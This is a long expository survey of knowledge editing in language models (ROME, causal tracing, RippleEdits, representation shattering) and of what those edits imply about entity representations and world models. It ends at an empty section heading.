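The best-known method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They looked for the layers that supply a fact, then overwrote the fact in one of them.

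### Causal tracing

To find the layers, Meng and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, three times on each prompt:

1. Run "The Space Needle is in downtown" as usual and save all the internal vectors. The model answers "Seattle".
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one vector to its saved value. The rise in the probability of "Seattle" measures that vector's effect.

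They call this causal tracing. It is an interchange intervention between a prompt and a noisy copy of the same prompt.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at the same token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6.

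Meng and colleagues also repeated the test with the MLP layers at that token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring a vector from one of the lowest layers then had little effect, while restoring one from a higher layer worked nearly as well as before. The early vector identifies the landmark, but the middle MLP layers seem to supply the fact.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that each middle MLP layer receives a vector that encodes the subject and adds properties it has memorised about the subject. Attention then copies the accumulated information to the final token. This matches Hypothesis C rather than A, because the key contains the subject but not the relation.

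### Overwriting one entry

ROME treats the second matrix of one MLP layer, W, as an associative memory. The key k* is the list of neuron activations at the last token of the name "Space Needle", averaged over 50 short random texts that end in the name. ROME then searches for a new value v*, an MLP output at that token that makes the model complete "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Paris". A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that the model still describes it as a tower.

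ROME then adds a single outer product to the matrix:

new W = W + (v* − W k*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

C describes how keys are usually distributed, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives W k* + (v* − W k*), which is v*, as intended. For another subject with the key k, the output changes by

(v* − W k*) × (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

If the fraction is 0.05, the other subject receives 5 percent of the change. Such cross-talk is usual in an associative memory, and C⁻¹ reduces it by giving little weight to directions that many keys share.

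To test the method, the researchers built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false facts, such as that the Louvre is in Rome. They edited 7,500 of them into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 percent of reworded prompts. They also checked similar subjects for which the old answer is still right, such as other sights in Paris. The old answer was more probable for 75.4 percent of these, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on reworded prompts (87.9 percent), but the old answer was more probable for only 40.4 percent of the similar subjects. With a method that edits knowledge neurons, the new answer was more probable in only 28.7 percent of cases, up from 22.2 percent without any edit.

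The effect also appeared in free text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician" and had invented the first vaccine. The model still described the physicist Robert Millikan as working in astronomy and astrophysics.

These results looked like strong support for the key-value account. Meng and colleagues had used that account to decide where and how to edit the model, and the edit changed the intended fact while leaving most others unchanged.

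However, the formula can insert a new pair into any matrix, even a random one, so it works whether or not the matrix stored the old fact. ROME also finds v* by running all the later layers and adjusting the vector until the answer changes. A successful edit therefore shows that later computations use what an MLP layer writes at the name, but not that the same layer had supplied the original fact.

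### Edits succeed where tracing finds little

If ROME overwrites a stored fact, it should work best in the layer that stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly. They traced each fact and then edited it at various layers. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that editing methods normally use, but edits within that range still changed them.

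Hase and colleagues also found that the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Tracing had little variation to explain, since ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last. But the finding held for other measures of success, for other editing methods and for GPT-2 XL. It also held for erasing or strengthening a fact the model already knew, where the location of the fact should matter more. Across all the tasks and methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 percent of the variation.

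Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition at layer 6 can outweigh "Seattle" whether layer 3 or layer 18 added it. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The alternative paths that Hochman and colleagues later found fit this idea. But Hase and colleagues also note that changing the order of a transformer's layers usually does great damage, so it should matter where information enters.

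Later work adds two possible reasons for the mismatch. One is that a fact may have no fixed location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. It gives only a few such examples, but they suggest that the result of a trace depends on the prompt's wording as much as on the fact. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-J, where formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule had their strongest effects in layers 2 to 4, and individual instances of the rule had theirs in layers 13 to 15.

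The other reason is that an edit may work through different components from the original fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after successful edits. Most of the added support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers, even when the edit had changed only MLP weights. Attention and MLP layers both reduced support for the old answer. If an edit's success depends mainly on whether attention picks up the new value, we can't expect tracing the old fact to predict which edits will succeed.

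Tracing may still find the right general region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the average tracing effect at each layer with the average success of edits there. The correlation was 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Meng and colleagues had also found that these averages agree, whereas Hase and colleagues compared tracing effects and edit success for individual facts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) still used tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma 2 2B, but also compared eight ranges of layers by making the same 1,000 edits in each.

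The mismatch is therefore evidence against the idea that each fact is stored in one particular layer, but not against a lookup spread over many layers, which the studies of individual neurons and layers had already suggested.

### One edit and six tests

A model edited to say that Paris is in Italy might still name the President of France as head of state of the country Paris is in. Early tests of editing would miss this, because they covered only the edited fact, its rewordings and unrelated facts. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for checking the consequences of an edit. It contains about 5,000 edits, each with questions about facts at most two steps from the edited one.

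In one of their examples, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The benchmark has six criteria:

| Criterion | What should be true after the edit | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | Change a fact that follows logically, here about another person |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | Use the new answer to find another fact |
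| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | Apply the edit when the prompt doesn't name Prince |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling | Treat two names as one person |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | Keep the other answers to the same question |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | Keep unrelated attributes |

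Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of the criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better. Edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models do worst on the two kinds of composition, and worse still as questions need more steps.

The expected answers are not always the only consistent ones. Siblings normally share their parents, so either Carminowe or Prince could take on the other's mother. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) discuss the same ambiguity for fathers in *ChainEdit*, and also point out that many questions depend on a further fact the model may not know. For example, an edit might change where someone studied, and the benchmark might then ask for the city. A model that puts the university in the wrong city will fail, even if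 it reasons correctly from its own beliefs.

### Better scores, but not from better inference

Park, Kim and Jo (2025), in *SUIT*, tested three newer methods on 100 RippleEdits edits to popular entities. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. AlphaEdit restricts the weight change to directions that the keys of unrelated facts don't use, and SUIT also restricts the key and value to the directions most relevant to the edit. These are the shares of correct answers:

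| Criterion | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 0.188 | 0.210 | 0.257 |
| Compositionality I | 0.256 | 0.482 | 0.497 |
| Compositionality II | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Subject aliasing | 0.131 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Preservation | 0.074 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Relation specificity | 0.220 | 0.597 | 0.500 |

Park and colleagues don't state which model they used for this test. Their main experiments use Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Qwen2.5 7B. Scores also vary widely between studies. Dong and colleagues measured 75.7 percent for MEMIT on aliases in Llama 3 8B, compared with 13.1 percent in this test.

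Two other methods score much higher on logical generalisation because they also write the consequences of an edit into the model. ChainEdit collects rules from the Wikidata database, such as that a person's mother is usually the father's spouse, and asks the model which of them hold generally. When someone edits a fact, it uses these rules to derive further facts and edits those too. In Llama 3 8B, this raised MEMIT's logical score from 18.6 to 58.7 percent. The success rate for the original edit fell from 99.8 to 90.0 percent, because MEMIT has trouble making several edits to the same subject.

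In 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues reported 72.1 percent for Llama 3 8B in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They plan the edits to a group of related facts together, so that the edits don't interfere with each other or with facts that should stay the same. AlphaEdit scored 60.5 percent in the same comparison, nearly three times its score in Park and colleagues' test. But Huang, Liu and colleagues gave every method the related facts to edit as well, so these scores are weak evidence of whether a model draws the conclusions itself.

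After an edit to one fact, someone has to supply the consequences separately. One would expect this if the facts have separate entries, but also if an entity state has independent attributes.

### What a failed ripple counts against

Failed ripples don't show that a language model has a list of facts and no unified representation of an entity, though people often take them as evidence of this. If the representation of Paris is a sum of attributes, an edit can replace the term for France with one for Italy and leave the other terms unchanged. Every computation that reads the country then gets Italy, but the language is still French. The ripple test for language fails even though there is one state with many readers, as in Hypotheses B and C. Hypothesis A also predicts this failure, so it can't distinguish A from B and C.

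Only the coherent entity-state account predicts that the language changes too, and only if the edit changes the right variable. ROME's edit could bypass the coherent state in two ways. ROME chooses its new value only to produce the desired answer to one kind of question, so that value could push the model towards "Italy" when the prompt asks for a country without changing whatever the model uses to work out the language. The edit may also come too late, if earlier layers have already added the language to the vector.

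A failed ripple thus has at least three explanations: the model stores the facts as separate entries, it has an entity state with independent attributes, or it has a coherent state that the edit bypassed. Applying a linear readout to the vector at the name after an edit could help to distinguish the last two. If the readout gave Italy and French, the attributes would be independent, at least after the edited layer. If it still gave France while the model answered "Italy", the edit would have bypassed the part of the state that the readout detects.

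The criteria also differ in how much they reveal about an entity's state. Logical generalisation includes facts about other entities, as in the sibling example, where keeping Prince's state coherent would not change Carminowe's. Aliasing tests whether different names for an entity lead to the same internal representation. The perfect scores of AlphaEdit and SUIT are consistent with a model that maps the names to one representation before the edited layers, though MEMIT's low score on the same test shows that the result depends on the editing method.

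Compositionality I comes closest to testing whether many computations can use an edited value. The editing method trains the new value to answer one question, and the test checks whether another computation can use it too. AlphaEdit passes in about half of cases, which is some evidence that the new value can be used for more than the question it was trained on.

These methods probably score zero on Compositionality II because of where they make the edit. The new value is tied to a key that appears at the end of the name "Prince", and a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name. If the model works out that the founder is Prince, it may do so only after the edited layers, or in a form that doesn't match the key. In either case it doesn't retrieve the new value, whatever kind of state it has.

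Cao and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. On 120 RippleEdits edits, ROME and MEMIT scored between 0 and 4 percent on Compositionality II. Two methods that leave the weights alone and change vectors in later layers did much better:

| Method | Where it intervenes | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One MLP layer | 0% | 4% |
| MEMIT | Five MLP layers | 0% | 3% |
| SAKE | The last layer's vector | 35% | 24% |
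| MEGA | Middle and late layers | 45% | 25% |

SAKE and MEGA don't need the key for "Prince" to appear, but both use a separate detector to decide whether the edit applies to a prompt. The detector may therefore perform part of the task that the question is meant to test. Both methods also made the edited fact itself less reliable. In GPT-2 XL, for example, the direct edit succeeded in 80 percent of cases with MEGA, compared with 96 percent with ROME.

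### An edit that damages other entities

An edit can also spread too far. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in a small model whose facts depend on each other. They arranged 2,048 entities in three separate circular orders. Each order has eight relations, which give the neighbours one to four places away in either direction. For instance, if entity 7 comes directly after entity 3, then entity 3 comes directly before entity 7.

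A two-layer transformer learned these facts from random walks through the orders. It recalled between 94 and 99 percent of the facts it had seen, and did equally well on relations the researchers had held back, which it had to infer from the others. When the researchers plotted its internal vectors in two dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the right order.

The researchers then used ROME to give one entity a false neighbour. The damage depended on how far the new neighbour was from the true one. They measured the distortion of the ring by the change in all the distances between entities:

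| Distance between the true and the false neighbour | Distortion of the ring | Change in accuracy on facts that ROME should preserve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | 1.8 | −1.9 points |
| 2 places | 21.9 | −66.7 points |
| 4 places | 27.9 | −75.4 points |

Nishi and colleagues call this representation shattering. Even edits that corrected the model's mistakes lowered its accuracy by about 22 points on average. Across edits, the loss of accuracy correlated strongly with the amount of distortion (r² = 0.905). They regard this as strong evidence, but not proof, that the distortion causes the loss. A large change to the weights could cause both.

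They found a milder version of this effect in Llama 3 8B, whose vectors for the months also form a ring. They used MEMIT to insert 36 false statements about which month comes eight, nine or ten months after another. The further the false month was from the true one, the more the ring broke up and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. Because the experiment used dozens of edits, it doesn't show that a single edit does comparable damage to a large model.

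Shattering is hard to explain if each fact is stored in its own entry, unrelated to the others, and the edit changes only that entry. It fits better with geometric memory, which Noroozizadeh and colleagues had suggested could make single facts harder to change.

Nishi and colleagues' study also strengthens the case against reading too much into edits that fail to change related facts. Before the edits, their model could infer facts it had never seen, so its knowledge was coherent in at least this sense. To stay coherent, it would have had to move an entity to a new place in the order and change many other facts to match. ROME instead forced one answer and damaged the structure that the other facts depended on. A model can thus have facts that constrain each other and still respond incoherently to an edit.

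Edits to real facts also cause this kind of damage. Huang, Liu and colleagues tested five methods on GPT-J and found that, on average, 65 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. The damage was greater where these facts had similar keys. Ordinary cross-talk could explain this pattern, so it isn't by itself evidence of a geometric structure.

### States built from the prompt

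Instead of changing the weights, one can state the new fact in the prompt. The model then has to build some representation of the fact as it reads, as it does with any story. Li, Nye and Andreas studied this with texts that describe, for example, several beakers of coloured liquid and what someone pours in or out. A linear probe could often recover a beaker's current contents from the model's vectors. When the researchers replaced the vectors for one beaker, the model's continuation of the text fitted the new contents.

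The two models in that study, BART and T5, read the input in both directions, so the vector at the first mention of a beaker can reflect what happens to it later. In models that attend only backwards, the vector for an early mention can't change, so any update has to go into the vectors of later tokens.

A language model must track which attribute belongs to whom. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt studied prompts that say where two people live, such as Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the model adds a matching vector, called a binding ID, to the representations of each person and their place. When they swapped the two people's vectors, the model also swapped their homes. The attribute can therefore stay at its own token, where a later computation finds it by its binding ID, without moving into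 the person's representation. This is closer to a key-value lookup than to an entity state.

The later paper *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examined nine models on ten tasks and found that they use more than one kind of label. When the prompt contains only a few pairs, a model can find the right one by its position. In longer lists, position becomes unreliable for pairs in the middle, and models then also use the content of the other member of the pair or a direct pointer to the answer.

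### Does the prompt change what the model recalls?

Cohen and colleagues found that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better on RippleEdits than any weight edit they tried, although it was far from perfect. If a model can combine a new fact in the prompt with what it already knows, for example to give the profession of Prince's new sibling, then weight edits fail partly because of how they insert the fact.

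Cao and colleagues got a very different result with IKE, which puts the new fact into the prompt along with worked examples. IKE succeeded on the direct question in 96 percent of cases in GPT-2 XL and 93 percent in LLaMA2-7B. But in those models, respectively, it scored only 1 and 5 percent on aliases, 9 and 6 percent on Compositionality I, and zero in both on Compositionality II.

The two studies used different prompts, models and selections of edits, so it is unclear which difference matters most. IKE's examples include some in which the new fact should make no difference, and a model might wrongly treat an alias as one of these cases. This can't be the whole explanation, since on CounterFact, IKE preserved only 17 percent of unrelated facts in GPT-2 XL and 34 percent in LLaMA2-7B. Putting a fact in the prompt doesn't ensure that the model will apply it to everything that follows from it.

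A model can also use a fact from the prompt together with facts from its weights without merging them into one state. If "Paris is in Italy" comes before another mention of Paris, attention can carry "Italy" to the second mention. The vector there might then contain Italy instead of France, and perhaps Italian instead of French. Alternatively, the vector might keep the stored facts, while attention heads at the end of the prompt fetch "Italy" from the earlier sentence.

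Hernandez and colleagues' results with misleading prompts suggest that information in a prompt commonly determines the answer without replacing what the model has recalled. GPT-J repeated the false answer from the prompt, but the linear map often still found the true one in the vector at the last mention of the subject, which the false statement could have changed.

Cao and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared IKE with the weight edits. In both, most of the support for the new answer came from attention in the middle and late layers, which is also where models usually extract an attribute from the name. The old and new facts may therefore compete mainly where the model reads out an answer.

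This separation is not complete, since the year in Niwa and colleagues' prompts did change the vector at the footballer's name. But a year helps the model select among facts it already knows, whereas "Paris is in Italy" contradicts one. The evidence for merging is therefore stronger for context that fits the stored facts than for context that should override them.

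## Whether one representation with many readers is a world model

Suppose a model stores the fact that Paris is in France in one representation, which many later computations read. Some researchers would call this a small world model, while others reserve the term for a system that can predict what happens next. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes three published definitions. One requires internal representations that simulate parts of the external world. Another requires representations that preserve as much of the environment's causal structure as an agent needs for its tasks. An entity state could meet some definitions but not others.

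### A minimal definition

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, look for the weakest definition that still excludes trivial cases. Let w be the state of the world, x the data that someone collects from it, and z(x) the network's internal state after it has processed x. The network contains a world model if

g(z(x)) = φ(w)

Here φ maps the world to a simplified description, and g reads the same description from the internal state. In one of their examples, a network learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one neuron tracked whether the review was positive. The world includes the reviewer and their feelings, φ is a person's judgement of those feelings, and g reads that neuron.

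Both maps must be simple, in a sense the researcher fixes in advance. For example, g might have to be linear, and φ might have to be something a person can judge quickly. If g could be any function, it could do all the computation itself, and almost any network would contain a model of almost anything. The equation only has to hold approximately. The definition doesn't require the network to simulate anything, so a static representation is enough.

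A stored fact fits this scheme less well than a review does. A network can infer how a reviewer feels from a review because the feeling affects the text, but the name "Paris" doesn't depend on which country Paris is in. If the city became part of Italy, φ would give Italy, but the prompt would stay the same and g would still give France. The two sides agree only while the geography matches the training text and the only thing that varies is which city someone is writing about.

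Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model local if it holds for only some states of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems can only have local ones. A model's knowledge of cities is local in this sense. It is also uneven across attributes, since linear maps recover some far better than others.

### Learned, emergent and causal

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add conditions to exclude cases where the network does nothing interesting. They call a world model learned if no equally simple map can extract the same picture directly from the data. Their main worry is word co-occurrence, meaning counts of how often words appear near each other. Older methods that only compress these counts, such as latent semantic analysis, already produce directions for gender or for the link between a country and its capital.

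In a well-known result, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that linear probes can recover the locations of places and the dates of events from language models' vectors. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg respond that more work would be needed to show that this world model is learned. In the recorded lecture *Language Models as World Models*, Andreas (2024) likewise notes that map-like structures appear even in language models from before neural networks.

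The doubt is greater for a city's country than for its location. Sentences that say Paris is in France put the two names close together, so counts of which words appear together contain the fact almost directly. The position of Paris on a map has to be inferred from many of these counts combined.

A language model's input is tokens rather than counts, however, and for tokens the condition is oddly strict. One can write a single-token name as a list of zeros with a 1 in one place. A linear map can then assign any attribute to any name, because it has a separate column for each name. Taken literally, the condition implies that no attribute of a single-token city could count as learned.

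To avoid such problems, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suggest a control in which the trained part of the network is replaced with a random function and the simple map is fitted again. If the map must also work for cities it was not fitted on, random vectors fail, as they did in the experiments with invented facts. Attributes can then count as learned, although the fairly good probe results at layer 0 show that some of them can be predicted from names alone.

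A world model is emergent if no simple map can extract it from the network's output. A network that learns to classify reviews as positive or negative must represent their sentiment, so finding sentiment there is no surprise. The same problem arises for factual recall, because the model learns to continue "Paris is in the country of" with "France", and the output for this prompt reveals the attribute.

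After "People in Paris speak", the output is "French", which doesn't determine the country because French is spoken in several countries. If the representation of Paris still contains France, it contains more than this answer requires. But the model learned to name the country after other prompts, so the country was still a training target. A clearer case of emergence would be an attribute that almost never appears in text but helps predict many things that do. A city's coordinates may nearly fit this description.

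The causal condition has the best support. A causally complete world model determines the whole output, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg don't expect to find one in a large language model. The weaker version of the condition only requires the world model to determine some aspect of the output, as the neuron in the review network does. When the researchers who found that neuron fixed its value, the network wrote positive or negative text to match. Swapping a city's continent has a similar, though less reliable, effect on the model's answers.

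### The database objection

A table might have one row per city and columns for country, language and river. A route planner, a phrase book and a customs form all read from it. If someone changes the country of Paris to Japan, all three programs use the new value, and the language column still says French. If someone replaces the contents of the whole table, the programs work as before. Reading an attribute only requires selecting its column, which is about as simple as a mapping can be.

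The table has one record for each city and many readers of that record, so it passes every test that favours an entity state over separate entries for each subject and relation. Yet it is natural to say that the table only records what someone typed into it and doesn't model the cities. If that is right, fan-out can't show that a language model has a world model, because a mere record of the world can have fan-out too.

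The minimal definition doesn't exclude the table of cities, because the table has a row that stands for Paris. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do exclude a program that predicts the tic-tac-toe board by looking up the sequence of moves in a list, but that program has no internal state that stands for the board.

Requiring coherence doesn't settle whether the representation is a world model either, because a database's attributes can also constrain one another, at least where its designer has linked them. A well-designed database stores each country's currency only once, in a separate table of countries, so changing Paris's country to Japan automatically changes its currency to the yen.

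One response is to accept that a database can be a world model. Marcus uses the term this way for conventional software in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. A video game's world model, for example, is its record of entities and their locations, properties and motions. If the term is used this way, the comparison with a database is no longer an objection. But the game's program also moves the characters and updates their positions, which a static table of cities does not do.

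### How an entity state might differ from a table

A language model can recognise an entity under many descriptions, whereas a table returns a row only for the exact key. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responds to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in several languages and to pictures of the bridge. Its strongest activations occur only for this bridge, so it isn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When Anthropic's researchers fixed its activation at ten times its usual maximum, the model wrote that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

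A table with a list of aliases can also accept several names, but someone has to enter each one, while the model can handle descriptions that no one listed. This difference concerns how the model finds the record rather than what the record contains. A search engine in front of the same table would also accept loose descriptions, without changing what the table stores.

A stronger reply is that an entity state may serve readers that did not exist when the model learned it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, propose a test for this, which they call an inductive bias probe. It teaches a trained model many small, made-up tasks and checks how the model extends them to new inputs. In the simplest version, the researchers give each state of the world a random label, 0 or 1, and train the model on a few examples. If the model organises its inputs by state,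 its predictions should have two properties:

- Two inputs that lead to the same state should receive the same label.
- Two inputs that lead to different states should often receive different ones.

One could apply this to cities by inventing a label for each country and teaching the model the labels of a few cities. A model that uses the country as a variable should then give Lyon the label it learned for Paris, while a model that stores an unrelated entry for each city would not be expected to.

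In one experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a transformer that had learned to predict the positions of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet, which in Newton's theory follows from the masses and positions. Its predictions were poor, and the formulas that best fit them were nonsensical laws of gravity that differed from one set of data to another. The model could predict orbits but could not use a general law to predict forces. The study did not test stored facts.

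This test is harder than the freeze-and-swap test for invented facts, which gave new contents to the old readers. But a plain table can also pass it if the person writing the new program knows which column to use. The reply therefore distinguishes entity states from storage that only one reader can use, but not from a well-organised database.

A model that only needs to fit its training data may have no reason to build a shared state if computing each answer separately is simpler. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) shows when it is simpler. Zhang, Chen and Chen treat all variables as strings of +1 and −1 and write each function as a sum of products of these numbers. The degree of a function is the largest number of inputs in any one product, so x₁ + x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. The complexity of a computation with several steps is the sum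 of the steps' degrees.

For a single task, Zhang and colleagues prove that a solution that first recovers the hidden variables behind the data is never simpler than the simplest direct solution. With many tasks, the complexity of this shared representation counts only once, and each task that it makes simpler reduces the total. The shared solution is certain to be simpler overall once these reductions add up to more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables. With 10 hidden variables and a reduction of 5 per task, more than 20 tasks are enough.

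They also prove that, with an unlimited supply of tasks and a slight preference for simple ones, the simplest representation consists of the true hidden variables, though their order and signs may differ. The proof requires that every combination of values of the hidden variables be possible and that a small share of tasks have one of the variables as their answer.

The argument from efficiency therefore fails as a general reply. Predicting text involves a very large number of tasks, so a shared state may simply be the most efficient way to do it. The path-star experiments are better evidence that models don't just end up with the most efficient storage, but they used small networks and artificial graphs. Efficiency also doesn't disqualify a representation as a world model, and Mitchell counts compression among the usual features of one.

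### Maps, orreries and simulators

Andreas ranks models by the questions they can be used to answer, instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. In his solar system examples, a map shows the sizes of the planets or their distances from the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with a crank, also shows where the planets will be at a later time. It can be used to predict an eclipse, but not to show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its gears fix the orbits. Showing that requires a simulation of the forces between the bodies. In Mitchell's summary of a written version of this scale, the weakest model is a lookup table with memorised answers to a fixed set of questions.

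Andreas compares a language model's stored knowledge of facts to a map. He places language models generating ordinary text somewhere between maps and orreries (mechanical models of the solar system), and higher on that scale if they can use tools or write out intermediate steps.

A map is more than a list of answers because it can be used to answer questions that nobody prepared for. The coordinates of 100 cities are only 200 numbers, but they determine 4,950 distances between pairs of cities. An entity state with separate attributes can be used to answer fewer such questions, such as whether two cities share a language. A map also needs a user to work out the answers, and Mitchell asks what plays that part inside a brain or a machine. In the entity-state account, the readers do. A network may hold every city's latitude, but without a reader that compares two latitudes, it can't use them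 to tell which city is further north.

This scale also gives a reason not to expect much from edits. Andreas compares an edit that makes Sundar Pichai the chief executive of Apple instead of Google to tearing out a piece of a map and pasting it somewhere else. No one would expect the rest of the map to change to match, and a map can be useful without doing that. Andreas does want the map to be free of internal contradictions, which is close to what a coherent entity state requires.

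### Checking a whole map through behaviour

Probes and swaps test one attribute at a time. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model's behaviour fits any single consistent world. It used worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a street map on which each turn leads from one intersection to another.

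Checking whether a model's next step is legal isn't enough to show that it has a world model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of states because a column is rarely full. Two different boards may also allow the same moves until many more discs have been dropped.

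Vafa, Chen and colleagues compare whole continuations. Their compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. Their distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are valid after only one of them. For a city, the compression test would require the model to allow the same facts after "Paris" and "the capital of France", and the distinction test would require it to distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

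The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Linear probe finds the intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
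| Shortest paths with changed street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest paths met the usual standards for having a map of Manhattan. It found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new pairs of start and destination, and a linear probe could usually read its current location. But when two routes led to the same intersection, the model usually allowed different continuations after each.

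The researchers drew a street map from the routes generated by the model trained on random walks, and it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. Occasional errors can't explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The inconsistency had practical effects. The shortest-path model produced a valid route in 99 percent of cases when the researchers left its turns unchanged. Its success rate fell to 69 percent when they replaced 1 percent of its turns with random legal ones, and to 8 percent when they replaced 10 percent. The model trained on random walks still succeeded in 74 percent of cases when they replaced three quarters of its turns.

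Large language models showed a similar gap in puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues for a single answer, but its compression precision was 21 percent. Across all eight models, precision ranged from 8 to 53 percent. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

The Manhattan result shows that a probe can read a variable from a network's vectors even when the network's behaviour fits no consistent world. The same could be true of entity states for cities, and a high probe score for country and language would not rule this out.

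### Definitions that require change

Two papers from 2026 exclude or set aside static knowledge. In one of them, *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim argues that a world model needs a state that goes beyond the current observation, changes over time in a way that predicts the future, and reflects the consequences of actions. Kim excludes representations that encode meaning without modelling change, because the term "loses content" if it covers every system with useful internal vectors. On this view, the entity state for Paris is not a world model, however many computations read it.

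Kim also restates a result from causal inference that bears on coherence, which is that a model trained only on observations can learn correlations without learning what would happen if someone intervened. Most text describes cities that stay in their countries. A language model can learn from it that people in French cities use the euro and mostly speak French, and still have no basis for predicting which of these would change if a city became part of another country. It would need texts about such changes, or some general knowledge of how laws and languages work.

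Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a stricter definition for agents that act in an environment. Let z be the internal state at some moment and a the agent's next action. A world model is faithful if

predicted next state(z, a) = internal state after observing the real result of a

The definition also requires the internal state to preserve everything about the environment's true state. This doesn't rule out spatial maps as models, since the analysis excludes them as a different kind of world model.

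They tested the dynamics directly because other tests can miss a failure. In one demonstration, they kept the encoding of the state perfect and added noise to the predicted transitions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but the agent did worse at its task. Good performance doesn't prove that the dynamics are accurate either, since in a system trained on 30 tasks, the accuracy of the predicted states had no clear relation to the reward (a rank correlation of −0.11). They conclude that none of the three leading systems they studied solves its tasks by modelling the environment faithfully.

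The equation can be applied to text, although it would be odd to hold language models to a standard that purpose-built world models fail. If a story says that Ana has moved from Paris to Tokyo, the model's representation of where Ana lives should match the one it would have if the story had placed her in Tokyo from the start. The studies of beakers and other states built from text come closer to this than any study of stored facts.

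### Grades of understanding

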